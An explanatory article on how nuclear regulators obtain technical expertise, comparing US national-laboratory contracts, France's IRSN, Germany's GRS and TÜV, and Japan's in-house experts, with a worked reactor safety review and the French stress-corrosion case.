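# Technical support organizations and national laboratories behind nuclear regulators

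## What nuclear regulators need experts for, and who supplies them

A technical support organization, or TSO, gives a nuclear regulator scientific and technical assessments but does not grant or refuse licences. Most countries with nuclear power have a TSO or something similar, because regulators have to check claims that rest on computer codes, experiments and specialist knowledge, and few government offices have all of these. There are four established arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) buys much of its technical work from national laboratories. France kept a separate public institute, IRSN, until the end of 2024. Germany relies on standing expert companies, GRS and the TÜV organizations. Japan moved the staff of its support organization, JNES, into the regulator in 2014. Governments that are now building bodies to test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute,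 face a similar choice about where to place their experts.

The regulator's central function is authorization, since nobody may build or run a nuclear installation without its permission. *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12, 2018), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues international safety standards, groups the regulator's other core functions around this one. They include writing regulations, reviewing safety claims, inspecting plants and enforcing the rules. The applicant, the company that asks for permission, has the prime responsibility for safety and must supply the safety demonstration, which the regulator and its experts only check. An assessment by a technical support organization (TSO) can never make up for a deficient analysis by the applicant, according to the IAEA's reference document *Technical and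 Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (TECDOC-1835, 2018).

### One safety claim under review

If a large pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, the core can lose its cooling water within half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with around 6 per cent of full power, or about 180 megawatts in a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts. Until emergency pumps refill the core, the cladding (the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel) gets hotter. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. US rules therefore require applicants to show by calculation that the cladding temperature would not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) in such an accident.

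Suppose an applicant reports a peak temperature of 2,020 °F (1,104 °C), which is 180 °F below the limit. This temperature was calculated, not measured, using a code that divides the reactor into many small volumes and solves equations for the mass, momentum and energy of the water and steam in each. Several inputs are uncertain, such as the decay heat and the rate at which steam carries heat away, so the applicant ran the code 59 times, each time drawing those inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and submitted the highest result.

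Fifty-nine is the smallest number of runs for which the highest result has at least a 95 per cent chance of reaching or passing the 95th percentile of all possible results. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of landing below that percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The chance that at least one reaches or passes it is therefore 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.952. This calculation covers only the inputs that the applicant chose to vary, so a mistake in the physics of the code affects all 59 runs and goes unnoticed.

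According to IAEA TECDOC-1835, reviewers read the regulator's request, make a first analysis of the submission and its risks, choose methods and tools, carry out their own verification studies and calculations, have colleagues cross-check the results, and then report and file them. In the pipe-break example, the reviewers notice on first reading that the applicant's code treats old fuel pellets like new ones. Uranium dioxide pellets conduct heat less well the longer they have been in the reactor, so old fuel runs hotter at its centre and holds more heat when the pipe breaks. When the reviewers raise this, the applicant answers that the effect is small and that the margin covers it.

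To settle the matter, the experts carry out a confirmatory analysis, a calculation or test done for the regulator to check an applicant's result. They use a different code and first run it with the applicant's inputs, which gives 2,110 °F (1,154 °C). This is 90 degrees higher than the applicant's result, but the difference comes from the two codes and the people who set them up, and is no great cause for concern. The experts then put in the poorer conductivity of old pellets and get 2,230 °F (1,221 °C). That change adds 120 degrees and puts the temperature 30 degrees over the limit, so the applicant's claim fails. Without the first run, the experts could not have told how much of the total 210-degree gap came from the fuel and how much from the change of code.

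The regulator can then refuse the licence, demand a new analysis or accept the plant on tighter terms. Suppose the applicant corrects its model and offers to cap the power of the hottest fuel rods. It now calculates a peak temperature of 2,090 °F (1,143 °C), the experts calculate 2,160 °F (1,182 °C), and the regulator grants the licence with the cap as a binding condition. Experts can assess how reliable a 40 °F margin is, but the regulator has to judge whether the public should live with a margin of that size, because it is responsible for the licence.

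The second code may be wrong too. If both codes take their heat-transfer formulas from the same old experiments, they may agree and both be wrong, and only new tests would reveal it. So the review needed people who knew about ageing pellets, a second code that somebody maintains, and test data to check both codes against. No regulator can assemble all this in the months after an application arrives. The IAEA reports in TECDOC-1835 that many in the field think gaining and keeping expertise takes a TSO as much effort as directly supporting the regulator. The share of budget spent on research and development varies widely. In 2015 it was 3 to 5 per cent at the Canadian regulator's technical branch, 41 per cent at IRSN, 54 per cent at GRS and 72 per cent at VTT, the Finnish research centre that supports Finland's regulator.

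### What the IAEA's texts require, and what they leave open

The basic rule is Requirement 20 of the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1). A regulator must obtain expert advice or services as necessary, but "this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". In the example, a regulator that licensed the plant at 2,230 °F would remain responsible for that decision even if its advisers had raised no objection.

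The IAEA uses "shall" in its requirements and "should" in its guides. It explains in *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), or GSG-4, that its statute makes the standards binding on its own operations and on operations it assists in member states. For other operations, states can use the standards as a reference for their own rules, although international conventions contain similar requirements that bind the countries that have joined them.

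GSG-4, the IAEA's guide on outside advice until GSG-12 replaced it in 2018, defined an external expert as any individual or organization outside the regulator with recognized competence in safety. Such experts include government laboratories, universities, foreign regulators, advisory committees and the regulator's own recent retirees. GSG-4 recommended that, whichever experts it hires, the regulator be an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledge in house to spot a problem, frame the request, follow the work and evaluate the answer. GSG-12 kept this advice and added that regulators should not delegate responsibility for their core functions.

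TECDOC-1835 defines a technical support organization (TSO) as an organization, or a unit of one, that a regulator or government has designated or otherwise recognized as a source of expertise for the regulator. A TSO may be a department of the regulator, so it is not always an external expert. An individual consultant, such as a retired inspector on a short contract, can be an external expert but does not qualify as a TSO, because a TSO has to maintain its expertise over the long term.

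Under this classification, the United States, like Canada and Japan, has an internal TSO, the NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The label fits awkwardly with the NRC's heavy use of national laboratories, though the IAEA notes that internal TSOs commonly draw on laboratories and universities for extra support. The IAEA's figures for 2015 suggest that this outside support may be substantial in the NRC's case. The NRC office had a budget of €90 million and 205 permanent staff, or about €440,000 per person. IRSN, with €280 million and 1,624 staff, and GRS, with €60 million and 350, both had roughly €170,000 per person. The most likely explanation is that the NRC office spent much of its budget on contractors, though the organizations may have counted their staff and budgets differently.

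Other cases also fit the definitions poorly. South Korea's TSO, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, carries out periodic and pre-operational inspections that the law assigns to it, which is part of the regulator's own job elsewhere. For Britain, the document lists a 55-person directorate of Amec Foster Wheeler, a private engineering firm, as a TSO. The definition is broad enough to cover almost any arrangement a country already has, which probably helped the contributors agree on it.

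TECDOC-1835 also ranks below the requirements and the guides. According to its editorial note, the views in it are those of the contributors and not necessarily those of the IAEA. The document grew out of TSO conferences and takes the TSOs' perspective. Its arguments for generous research budgets and for a TSO's freedom from its regulator therefore come from an interested party, though that does not make them wrong.

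### The TSO Forum and ETSON

The same conferences led to a permanent forum. According to *TSOF*, a web page by Russia's TSO, SEC NRS, a conference in Tokyo in October 2010 concluded that the IAEA should foster a "TSO Forum" that would meet between the big conferences and work with regional networks and the existing forum for regulators. The Jožef Stefan Institute (2019), a Slovenian research centre, dates the forum's creation to 2010 and its steering committee's to 2012. The forum is for cooperation and exchanging information. A more practical result is a self-assessment method, which the IAEA based on TECDOC-1835 so that states could examine and develop their own technical capabilities. According to the IAEA's proceedings of a 2018 conference in Brussels, participants promoted the method especially for countries starting out in nuclear power.

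Europe's own network, the European Technical Safety Organisation Network (ETSON), was founded in 2006 and now has sixteen members. Its most useful publications for a reviewer are a general Safety Assessment Guide and a set of Technical Assessment Guides, in which members have collected good practice for reviews like the one described above. In October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident, ETSON also published a position paper on research needs for existing and newer reactor types.

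Neither ETSON nor the forum has binding authority. ETSON cannot oblige a member to follow its guides in a given review, or a national regulator to heed the result, and the forum cannot require a country to have a TSO. Even the IAEA's General Conference, which is made up of the member states, only encouraged them in 2017 "to consider establishing" one. If a TSO loses its budget or its freedom to publish, its peers abroad may sympathize, but they cannot restore either.

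### Independence from whom?

All these texts call for independent advice, but "independent" can describe several relationships that are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it can help to ask who would have preferred a lower number than the 2,230 °F the experts found, and what power that party has over the experts.

The applicant has the most obvious conflict of interest, because it loses money if a claim fails. For outside experts, the IAEA's GSG-4 lists two warning signs of a conflict, which are shareholdings or funding that tie the expert to the nuclear industry, and work for an applicant, designer or vendor on the same or a closely related issue in any country. TECDOC-1835 covers technical support organizations that serve both regulators and industry, which should not do the same analyses for both or use the same people, equipment or tools. But the IAEA concedes that regulators and industry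 use the same analytical tools in many areas, and there the minimum is that different people use them separately. GSG-4 also concedes that a regulator may find no competent expert who is free of every potential conflict, in which case it should watch the work closely and check the advice for bias. To do that, the regulator must be able to recognize bias in a calculation it could not do itself.

A public body whose task is to develop or expand nuclear power may have no money in a plant and still want its design to succeed. GSG-4 treats close links to such a body as a conflict of interest in their own right. This matters in the United States, where the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and owns most of the laboratories that advise the NRC.

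Independence from government is harder to secure. A minister who wants the plant running before winter can cut a public institute's budget or replace its director without ever raising the technical question. Under GSG-4, political opinion should never influence an expert's judgement, and in TECDOC-1835 the IAEA calls a stable and sufficient budget essential. Public ownership removes pressure from shareholders but does not protect against political pressure, and may well increase it.

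The regulator itself can have a stake in what its experts find. If it had already accepted the same treatment of old pellets at six other plants, the figure of 2,230 °F would embarrass the office that commissioned it. GSR Part 1 therefore requires clear limits on how far a regulator may control and direct a dedicated support organization. The IAEA explains in GSG-12 that the experts need room to pursue an investigation until they can give definitive and independent advice. TECDOC-1835 goes further and favours a TSO with its own management, free to set its own objectives, methods and research.

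An internal TSO cannot be fully independent of the regulator, and TECDOC-1835, which accepts internal TSOs without reservation, does not fully resolve this problem. It recommends that a TSO record differing expert opinions, including a failure to reach consensus, and have a process for handling disagreements with the regulator. The IAEA also credits internal experts with several advantages. The regulator can reach them without tenders or contracts, they know its methods, and the risk of a conflict with industry work is lower. Moving experts into the regulator therefore makes them more independent of the applicant but less independent of the regulator. Whether that is a good trade depends on where the pressure on experts comes from in that country.

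The table sets the four arrangements side by side. The French entry describes the position before the merger of 2025.

| Arrangement | Who owns the expert body | Who pays | Who publishes the assessments | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with national laboratories (United States) | Mostly the Department of Energy; contractors run most of the laboratories | The NRC, by agreement for each piece of work | As a rule the NRC, in its own report series | The NRC |
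| Separate public institute (France, IRSN) | The state | The state budget, with a levy on nuclear operators | The institute | The nuclear safety authority, ASN |
| Standing expert companies (Germany, GRS and TÜV) | GRS: the federal government, two federal states and the TÜV organizations. TÜV: private associations | The ministry that commissions the work; licensees bear the cost of TÜV reviews | GRS publishes its research; TÜV opinions go to the ministry | The ministry of the federal state concerned, under federal supervision |
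| Experts inside the regulator (Japan) | The state, as part of the regulator | The regulator's budget | The regulator | The regulator's commissioners |

The last column shows that all four comply with Requirement 20, because a public authority signs the licence no matter who does the calculation. They differ more in the publication column. IRSN could publish a finding like 2,230 °F under its own name, whereas in the American and Japanese arrangements publication is normally up to the regulator, even when the finding embarrasses it.

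## Contracting national laboratories: the American arrangement

Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear power in the United States, licensed it and owned the laboratories that studied its dangers. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the commission, giving licensing to the new NRC and the laboratories to an energy research agency, whose functions passed to the Department of Energy (DOE) three years later. The NRC was therefore responsible for checking reactors but had none of the facilities its predecessor had used to study them.

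Congress addressed this gap in section 205 of the act by creating the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, which recommends the research that licensing requires and either carries it out or contracts for it. The section also requires the head of every federal agency, including the energy research agency and others that had laboratories, to supply the research services that the NRC "deems necessary and requests", give it access to facilities, and help set priorities for the work. The NRC pays the cost.

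These provisions do not mention competitive bidding, but a duty to supply on request removes much of the reason for it. In practice, the NRC places work with DOE laboratories through interagency agreements, without inviting rival bids. The agreements cite the 1974 act as their authority and include a statement that, to the best of the signatories' knowledge, the work will not put DOE and its contractors in direct competition with private firms. The U.S. Code still provided for the research office in 2024, before the NRC's 2026 reorganization.

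### What the laboratories already have

The case for this arrangement is strongest where the work needs equipment that a regulator would seldom use. One example is Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which works mainly on nuclear weapons. The NRC's framework agreement with Sandia, *Technical Assistance in Support of Agency Programs* (2019), lists facilities the agency may use. One is a sealed pressure vessel in which experimenters can set off steam explosions and hydrogen detonations, or let a molten core erode concrete. Another is a research reactor that can test fuel inside its core. Sandia also has a hot cell, which is a shielded room for handling radioactive material, and a canyon where it burns shipping containers in pools of fuel.

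According to the agreement, only Sandia can test containers for carrying nuclear material by air, or run full-scale fire tests on large containers, in the United States. The NRC might need such a test once in several years. Sandia has tested weapon components for some sixty years, so the weapons programme presumably bears much of the cost of keeping the sites and their crews ready between NRC tests. A regulator with its own fire-test site would have to pay for its upkeep even in years without tests.

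Rare specialists pose a similar problem. A regulator could hire one or two physicists who study how radioactive material escapes from a melting core, but without experiments of their own they would probably fall behind the field. Much of this material leaves the core as vapour and fine particles, and the danger to the public depends on how much sticks to pipes and walls on the way out. Sandia has studied this for more than thirty years. Its measurements of how vapours and particles settle inside a reactor's cooling system helped to interpret what investigators found in the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Its researchers also developed the method that accident codes now use to calculate particle behaviour. The NRC has since used this work in its licensing rules and in considering new requirements after Fukushima.

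Continuity matters most when something unexpected happens. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC needed to know what an airliner crash would do to a nuclear plant, and ten years later it needed to assess the Fukushima accident. Both times, Sandia could apply codes it had maintained for decades. In urgent cases, the NRC can ask the laboratory to start work before they have agreed on the terms of the task.

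The NRC pays relatively little for all this. The Sandia agreement had a ceiling of $60.3 million for July 2019 to March 2024, or about $13 million a year, and committed the NRC to spend nothing until it placed an order. No regulator could build and staff even a few of the listed facilities for that amount. The list comes from a document written to show why Sandia was special, and parts of it are promotional, but the facilities are real and the NRC saves money by not duplicating them.

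### From a request to a published report

A framework agreement like Sandia's only sets the terms. The NRC issues a task order for each piece of work, and must first justify using a DOE laboratory. The NRC official in charge of the task does market research, certifies that the work will not compete with private firms, and explains which capability only the laboratory can offer. A contracting officer must approve this justification. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* had earlier called for a similar rule, under which offices would consider commercial sources, record their reasons for using a laboratory, and submit those reasons to independent review.

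The test as written is not very demanding. The official who wants the work also writes the justification for it, and the disciplines that can be part of a "unique" combination include demography, land-use review and socio-economics, which ordinary consultants also offer.

Past work also makes a laboratory look harder to replace. Reyes (2006), in *Chairman Review of an Acquisition for Spent Fuel Transport Risk Assessment*, explained why NRC staff wanted Sandia to do a $1.23 million study of the risks of moving spent fuel. Sandia had done the previous study, had developed the main risk code and had a worldwide reputation, and the staff knew of no better-qualified organization. These reasons were sensible, but each would be stronger after the new study, making the next contract even harder for a competitor to win.

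Once the justification is complete, the NRC sends the laboratory a request describing the work, the required reports and the time available. The laboratory responds with a staffing plan, a project plan and a cost estimate. The two sides then negotiate, and the NRC issues the order. The laboratory must also disclose any work for companies that the NRC regulates. Under the Sandia agreement, the NRC alone decides whether to place an order, but a contracting officer from DOE's nuclear weapons agency, which oversees Sandia, must review and approve each one, although Section 205 would make a refusal hard to defend.

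A smaller agreement with Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the NRC's *Nuclear Data Assessment for Advanced Reactors* (2019), shows what the NRC buys. Reactor codes require data on how likely a neutron of a given energy is to be absorbed by a nucleus, bounce off it or split it. Experimenters have measured these probabilities, and long experience with water-cooled reactors gives some assurance that the values work for such plants. Reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt use other materials and often faster neutrons, for which the data are sparser. NRC staff had learned of significant gaps affecting designs whose vendors were already in talks with the agency, so they asked Oak Ridge which data mattered and how far the gaps could distort safety calculations.

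The statement of work divides the job into four phases:

1. Oak Ridge identifies the data that most affect the chain reaction in each type of reactor.
2. It assesses how uncertain these data are and where they are missing.
3. It looks for existing experiments and records of irradiated fuel against which the data could be checked. Two NRC staff members then visit the laboratory for two days to review the work and give direction.
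4. It calculates what the uncertainties do to quantities that matter for safety, such as the strength of the control rods.

The fourth phase takes the most work, though its principle is simple. If a 1 per cent rise in one absorption probability lowers the calculated strength of the control rods by 0.3 per cent, then a 10 per cent uncertainty in that probability makes the rod strength uncertain by 3 per cent. If a second, independent probability contributes another 4 per cent, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²), or 5 per cent, rather than 7, because independent errors partly cancel. A real assessment covers many reactions and has to allow for errors that are not independent. Reviewers use the result to decide how much margin to demand from an applicant whose code relies on the same data.

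The NRC set a ceiling of $418,000 but committed only $100,000 at the start. When that money ran out, Oak Ridge could stop work until the NRC released more, and it did any work beyond the committed sum at its own risk. The agreement ran for just over 12 months, but the deadlines for the four phases and the final report add up to 18, not counting the initial planning or the NRC's time for comments. Unless Oak Ridge finished well ahead of these deadlines, the NRC would have to extend the agreement.

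During the work, the laboratory sends a monthly letter on progress and spending. Only one designated NRC official may give it technical instructions, which may suggest lines of inquiry but must not add work. Oak Ridge then submits a draft report, the NRC comments, and the laboratory has two months to respond and deliver the final version. In this case the NRC required a public report in its NUREG/CR series, the most formal kind that a laboratory writes for it. For other tasks it may order a technical evaluation report, which has a limited distribution, or a technical letter report. Because the NRC chooses the type of report before the work is done, it influences in advance who will read the findings.

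The NRC attaches standard terms to all its agreements with DOE laboratories. These require the laboratory to submit any paper or report to the NRC before release and give the NRC at least 60 days to comment. If the two disagree about the text, the dispute goes up through the management of both organizations and then to an ombudsman at the laboratory. If the ombudsman cannot settle it, the NRC may refuse to issue the work as a NUREG/CR and have the laboratory publish it under its own name, with a notice that the views are not the NRC's.

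On paper, this allows a laboratory to publish a finding that the NRC does not welcome. But the same terms let the NRC require corrections and deletions in the reports it has ordered, and the agreement makes all documents the NRC's property, which the laboratory may not use without written permission. These clauses are hard to reconcile with a right to publish over the NRC's objection. A laboratory that hopes for another task order also has little reason to test which clause would prevail.

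### The codes and their keepers

Besides individual studies, the NRC pays the laboratories to develop and maintain the computer codes its staff use to check applicants' claims. The main codes are spread across four laboratories.

| Laboratory | Code | What it calculates | Main use at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | MELCOR | How a core melts and how much radioactive material escapes | Checking accident claims for new and existing plants; risk studies |
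| Sandia | MACCS | How the release spreads through the air, and the resulting doses and harm | Studies of accident consequences |
| Oak Ridge | SCALE | How neutrons behave in reactors and fuel | Independent review of licensees' calculations |
| Idaho | SAPHIRE | How often accident sequences occur, given the failure rates of components | Judging the risk from equipment failures and inspection findings |
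| Pacific Northwest | FAST, which succeeded FRAPCON and FRAPTRAN | Temperature, gas pressure and deformation in a fuel rod | Checking that fuel stays within its limits |

Several of these codes work together. MACCS uses MELCOR's estimate of a release as input, and the NRC used the pair in SOARCA, its study of the consequences of severe accidents. In the pipe-break example, a fuel code such as FAST would supply the temperature of the old pellets, which the reviewers needed to show that the applicant's margin was too small.

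*Shift Monte Carlo Integration into Polaris* (2017), an NRC task order, illustrates the work involved in maintaining SCALE. Polaris, one part of SCALE, saves time by sorting neutrons into groups of similar energy. Another part, Shift, simulates the paths of individual neutrons and treats their energy as continuous, which takes longer but requires fewer approximations. The NRC wanted its reviewers to be able to run both from the same input so they could check the fast method against the slow one for new designs with little experimental data. Oak Ridge expected the work to take 1,900 staff-hours, about one person's working year, and the cost was capped at $500,000, including travel and administration.

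Like the two codes in the pipe-break example, these methods can agree and both be wrong, in this case because both rely on measured nuclear data. Two years later, the NRC ordered a nuclear-data assessment from Oak Ridge that addressed this weakness.

Codes also remain available after the projects that produced them end. Under an agreement with the NRC (2016), capped at $990,000 over five years, Oak Ridge tests, archives and distributes about 200 NRC-sponsored codes, most of which the agency no longer develops. The laboratory expected to send out between 50 and 125 packages a month, many of them to universities. Outsiders can therefore run many of the regulator's older codes and look for mistakes. The main current codes are distributed through separate international programmes, and industry also uses MELCOR and MACCS. Wider use means more people may find errors, but the regulator's calculation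 is a weaker check when the applicant uses the same code.

For reactors not cooled by water, the NRC has also relied on DOE for computer codes. In the Sandia agreement, the NRC expected to combine its older codes with newer ones that the Idaho laboratory had developed under a DOE modelling programme. This spared the NRC years of development, but it also meant that the NRC would check new designs partly with tools from the department that promotes them, and that DOE's priorities would affect which tools were ready in time.

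### What the NRC spends

In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with DOE laboratories, together worth about $365 million, or nearly $2 million each on average, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The agreements ran for several years, so the total is not annual spending, and it is too old to show what the laboratories receive today. Each NRC office managed its own agreements with little involvement by the others, which would have made it hard to see how much the agency relied on a given laboratory.

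The NRC received $944.1 million for the 2025 financial year and asked for $971.5 million for 2026. In its summary of the request, the NRC allocates $502.3 million to reactor safety, $141.4 million to materials and waste, $309.0 million to corporate support and $18.8 million to the inspector general. The summary does not list research or laboratory work separately, and its amounts combine salaries, contracts and travel. The research office's 2015 budget, which the IAEA reported as €90 million, is therefore still a useful guide to the scale of research spending, but not to its current level or the laboratories' share.

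The 2026 request would have raised the budget by 2.9 per cent while cutting staff by 4.4 per cent, from 2,921 full-time positions to 2,792. These totals alone do not show a shift to contractors. A regulator with more money and fewer staff may buy more outside expertise, but higher pay and other costs could equally explain the difference.

### The charge of dependence

Critics can also point to Sandia's work beyond the codes. Under the 2019 agreement, Sandia may help the NRC review applications, draft guidance and environmental statements, and support inspections, and may testify for it in court. Sandia also trains NRC staff, including the inspectors stationed at plants, in courses that range from introductory to advanced. A regulator trained partly by its supplier may find it hard to notice the supplier's mistakes.

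The NRC defines the work it wants from a laboratory and makes the regulatory decisions itself. The Sandia agreement bars the laboratory from making policy or regulatory decisions. The NRC writes the statement of work, chooses whether to place an order, comments on the draft and decides how to use the result. It can make later orders depend on how well the laboratory carried out earlier ones. Under the Oak Ridge terms, it also owns the source code of any software it has paid for, so it could in principle move the work elsewhere, although a new team would probably need years to master a large code.

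This answer is legally sound and consistent with the IAEA's rule that a regulator cannot delegate its responsibility. Whether it works in practice depends on the questions the NRC asks. In the nuclear-data agreement, for example, NRC staff knew about the data gaps before they commissioned any work, named the reactor types and safety quantities that worried them, and required Oak Ridge to explain its choice of data.

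The 2006 spent-fuel study is a more doubtful case. One objective in the draft statement of work that Reyes sent to the NRC's chairman was to "enhance public acceptance of spent fuel transportation risk estimates", although Sandia had not yet produced the new estimates. That wording came from the NRC rather than Sandia, but the NRC did plan to hire a different organization for the peer review so that Sandia would not be in charge of checking its own work.

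## A separate public expert institute: France's IRSN

Until the end of 2024, France split nuclear safety work between two public bodies. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) assessed the technical files under its own management and with its own budget, and the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the decisions. In the United States, a laboratory whose findings embarrass the NRC has to agree on the text of its report with the NRC, which commissioned it.

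The best argument for this separation is that reviewers make choices outsiders rarely see, and responsibility for the licence could bias those choices. In the pipe-break example, the reviewers had to decide how poorly old fuel pellets conduct heat, and measurements seldom give a single answer. Reviewers who must also refuse the licence, and answer for the lost electricity, have a reason to settle on a value that keeps the result below 2,200 °F. They could do this without being dishonest, just by stopping their search for problems a little sooner. Reviewers in a separate institute can report 2,230 °F and leave the regulator to deal with the consequences.

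Publishing the institute's opinion strengthens the argument, because if the authority licenses the plant despite that figure, anyone can compare the opinion with the decision and ask for the reason. The authority may have a good reason, such as a cap on the power of the hottest fuel rods, but it has to explain it.

Two members of the National Assembly, Dufour and Rome (2023), defended the French arrangement on similar grounds in *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du système dual en matière de sûreté nucléaire*. They wrote that it was meant to protect experts' judgement by relieving them of responsibility for the decision. They were not neutral, since they were arguing against a government plan to abolish IRSN. But they conceded that the separation was far from complete, because staff of the two bodies talked throughout a review and IRSN's experts knew what their findings might lead to.

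### Out of the Atomic Energy Commission

In France, the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was initially responsible for nuclear promotion, operation and safety. The state founded it in 1945 to develop the uses of atomic energy, and it set up a safety service in 1951. From 1960, a committee inside the CEA had to approve the construction, start-up and modification of nuclear installations.

In 1973 the government moved this control to a new service in the Ministry of Industry, but the experts stayed at the CEA. Other countries were then debating whether one organization should both promote nuclear power and assess its safety. The French government compromised in 1976 by grouping the experts in an Institute for Protection and Nuclear Safety (IPSN), still within the CEA. For about the next 25 years, the regulator's main experts worked for a promoter of nuclear power, as the NRC's laboratory experts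 still do.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident damaged public trust in this system, especially after disputes over what officials had said about the path of the radioactive cloud. In the 1990s, scandals over contaminated blood and mad cow disease led the government to separate expert assessment from risk management. Parliament created IRSN by a law of 9 May 2001. It took over IPSN and the state's radiation protection office in 2002, according to Dufour and Rome.

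The regulator gained its own independence later, in 2006, when ASN replaced a government directorate. Its five commissioners served six-year terms, and ministers could neither dismiss nor instruct them, a protection IRSN never had.

### Five ministers, a levy and a research budget

IRSN was legally a public establishment of an industrial and commercial character (EPIC), a state-owned body that operates largely under private law. It could hire staff on ordinary contracts and sell services, including radiation dosimetry and licences for its computer codes. In March 2023 it employed 1,770 people, all but 22 of them under private law.

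The ministers for the ecological transition, the armed forces, the energy transition, research and health jointly supervised IRSN. The energy transition minister was responsible for the country's energy supply. IRSN was well separated from ASN but less so from the government.

IRSN's budget had the same weakness. In 2022 it had €276.4 million, of which €167.4 million came from the state's research budget and €61.1 million from a levy on nuclear installations. Parliament and ministers set the levy, so an operator could not cut off an institute whose findings it disliked, but the government could. The state's research grant had fallen from €202 million in 2012. The levy grew, but the two sources combined still fell from about €250 million to €228.5 million, before adjusting for inflation. The levy also brings in less when a reactor closes, even though the experts may have as much work to do.

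ASN had little influence over this money. The law required the government to consult it on the part of the grant that paid for its technical support, but ASN's representatives told Dufour and Rome that the consultation came after ministers had settled the figures. ASN was nevertheless the institute's largest customer for expertise. About 430 full-time staff worked on its requests in 2022, which accounted for €82.7 million of the €110.3 million IRSN spent on technical support for public authorities. IRSN sent it 239 technical opinions that year.

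IRSN spent another €108.6 million on research, a little under 40 per cent of its budget. The law required the research to support the expert work, and IRSN chose much of it to fill gaps that its reviewers had found or expected. After Fukushima, for example, it studied passive safety systems, and it ran fuel experiments in the CABRI test reactor. The research also gave IRSN its own models for confirmatory analysis.

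IRSN did some of this research in partnership with EDF, which operates France's nuclear power plants, and the reactor builder Framatome. The partners shared costs and expertise, but the partnerships also tied the institute to firms whose claims it had to judge.

### One referral, step by step

In autumn 2021, EDF's ultrasonic inspection of a reactor at Civaux in western France suggested damage to a pipe in the safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water. EDF first suspected that repeated heating and cooling was the cause. When it cut the pipe out, its laboratory found cracks five to six millimetres deep in a wall three centimetres thick. Stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and the surrounding water act together to crack the metal, had caused them. The affected section lay before the first valve, so plant staff could not have isolated a leak there.

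EDF shut down Civaux's second reactor on 19 November and two more at Chooz in mid-December, according to ASN (2022). EDF soon found the same kind of crack at Penly, in a reactor of a different series, and realized that its whole fleet might have the problem. Twelve reactors were out of service because of the problem in the first half of 2022.

ASN referred the matter to IRSN on 11 February 2022. A referral set out the questions, the limits of the review and a deadline, and the two bodies normally discussed a draft first. Under their agreement for 2022 to 2026, IRSN could not start reading a file until it had that draft, which some ASN staff found slow. In this case, ASN asked, among other things, whether the interim measures that EDF introduced in April would reveal a leak early enough and avoid unnecessary strain on any cracked pipes. Most of EDF's reactors were still running at the time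 with pipes that nobody had checked for stress corrosion.

IRSN then followed its usual method. It appointed a lead reviewer, who read the file and asked specialists to contribute. The experts questioned the operator, and could send written questions, visit the site and ask for more documents. ASN's staff followed these exchanges but did not direct them. Before finishing its report, IRSN discussed its draft recommendations with the operator, which could then correct errors or promise improvements.

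IRSN (2022) reported the result to ASN in an opinion on 6 July. EDF had tightened the daily check on leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit. The existing rules allowed up to 230 litres an hour of leakage from unidentified or uncollected sources. EDF now also required staff to look for the cause if this leakage rose by 50 litres an hour in a day, or by 70 over a week. If they found a leak in one of the suspect pipes, they had to begin shutting the reactor down within eight hours. During the review, EDF also promised a daily check of the water collecting in a drain under the reactor building.

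Fire detectors could also warn of a leaking pipe, because steam can set them off. They covered 37 to 68 per cent of the rooms the pipes ran through, depending on the type of reactor. EDF agreed to measure leakage again after any such alarm, but it had not formally agreed to have every detector working when a reactor restarted after refuelling. IRSN's only recommendation was that EDF make this a requirement. In November, IRSN presented *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2022) to local information committees and listed the requirement among the changes EDF had made.

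For simpler questions, IRSN sent its opinion straight to ASN, which then wrote to the operator with its demands. More complex questions first went to one of seven standing expert groups, whose members came from universities, research laboratories, operators, foreign regulators and civil society. IRSN presented its report and recommendations to the group, which then gave ASN its own opinion.

In the stress-corrosion case, ASN approved EDF's inspection strategy at the end of July, before the whole sequence was complete, but wanted the Belleville 2 reactor checked sooner than EDF had planned. The standing group took up the subject in September. In ASN's *Avis complémentaire à l’avis CODEP-MEA-2022-038445 relatif aux fissures de corrosion sous contraintes* (2022), the group warned that the fault could affect several safety circuits of one reactor at the same time, which went beyond the assumptions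 of the safety case. IRSN was still answering the February referral in May 2023, when it gave an opinion on the pipes' strength, the growth of the cracks and the inspection methods (IRSN, 2023).

### Cattenom before the winter

IRSN's most consequential opinion in this affair concerned Cattenom 1, a reactor in north-eastern France. EDF had found signs of cracks there and wanted to postpone the repairs, at a time when France was short of electricity and winter was coming.

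To justify keeping a cracked pipe in service, an operator has to show that the crack will stay below a critical height, beyond which nobody can guarantee that the pipe will hold. The operator adds together the measured height, an allowance for measurement error (about one millimetre in IRSN's account), and the growth it expects before the repair. The critical height comes from a separate calculation that compares the most severe combination of loads with the strength of the metal. EDF wanted to run Cattenom 1 for eight more months, which brought the total close to the critical height.

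In its opinion of 26 October 2022, IRSN (2022) rejected this case as insufficiently robust. EDF had refined the standard calculation in ways that no longer guaranteed a worst-case load. It had inspected only about a third of the welds, using a new ultrasonic technique that was not yet qualified. At some welds, the technique could not reach the whole area where cracks might form. Any one of these gaps might have been tolerable with a large margin, but EDF's case had almost none.

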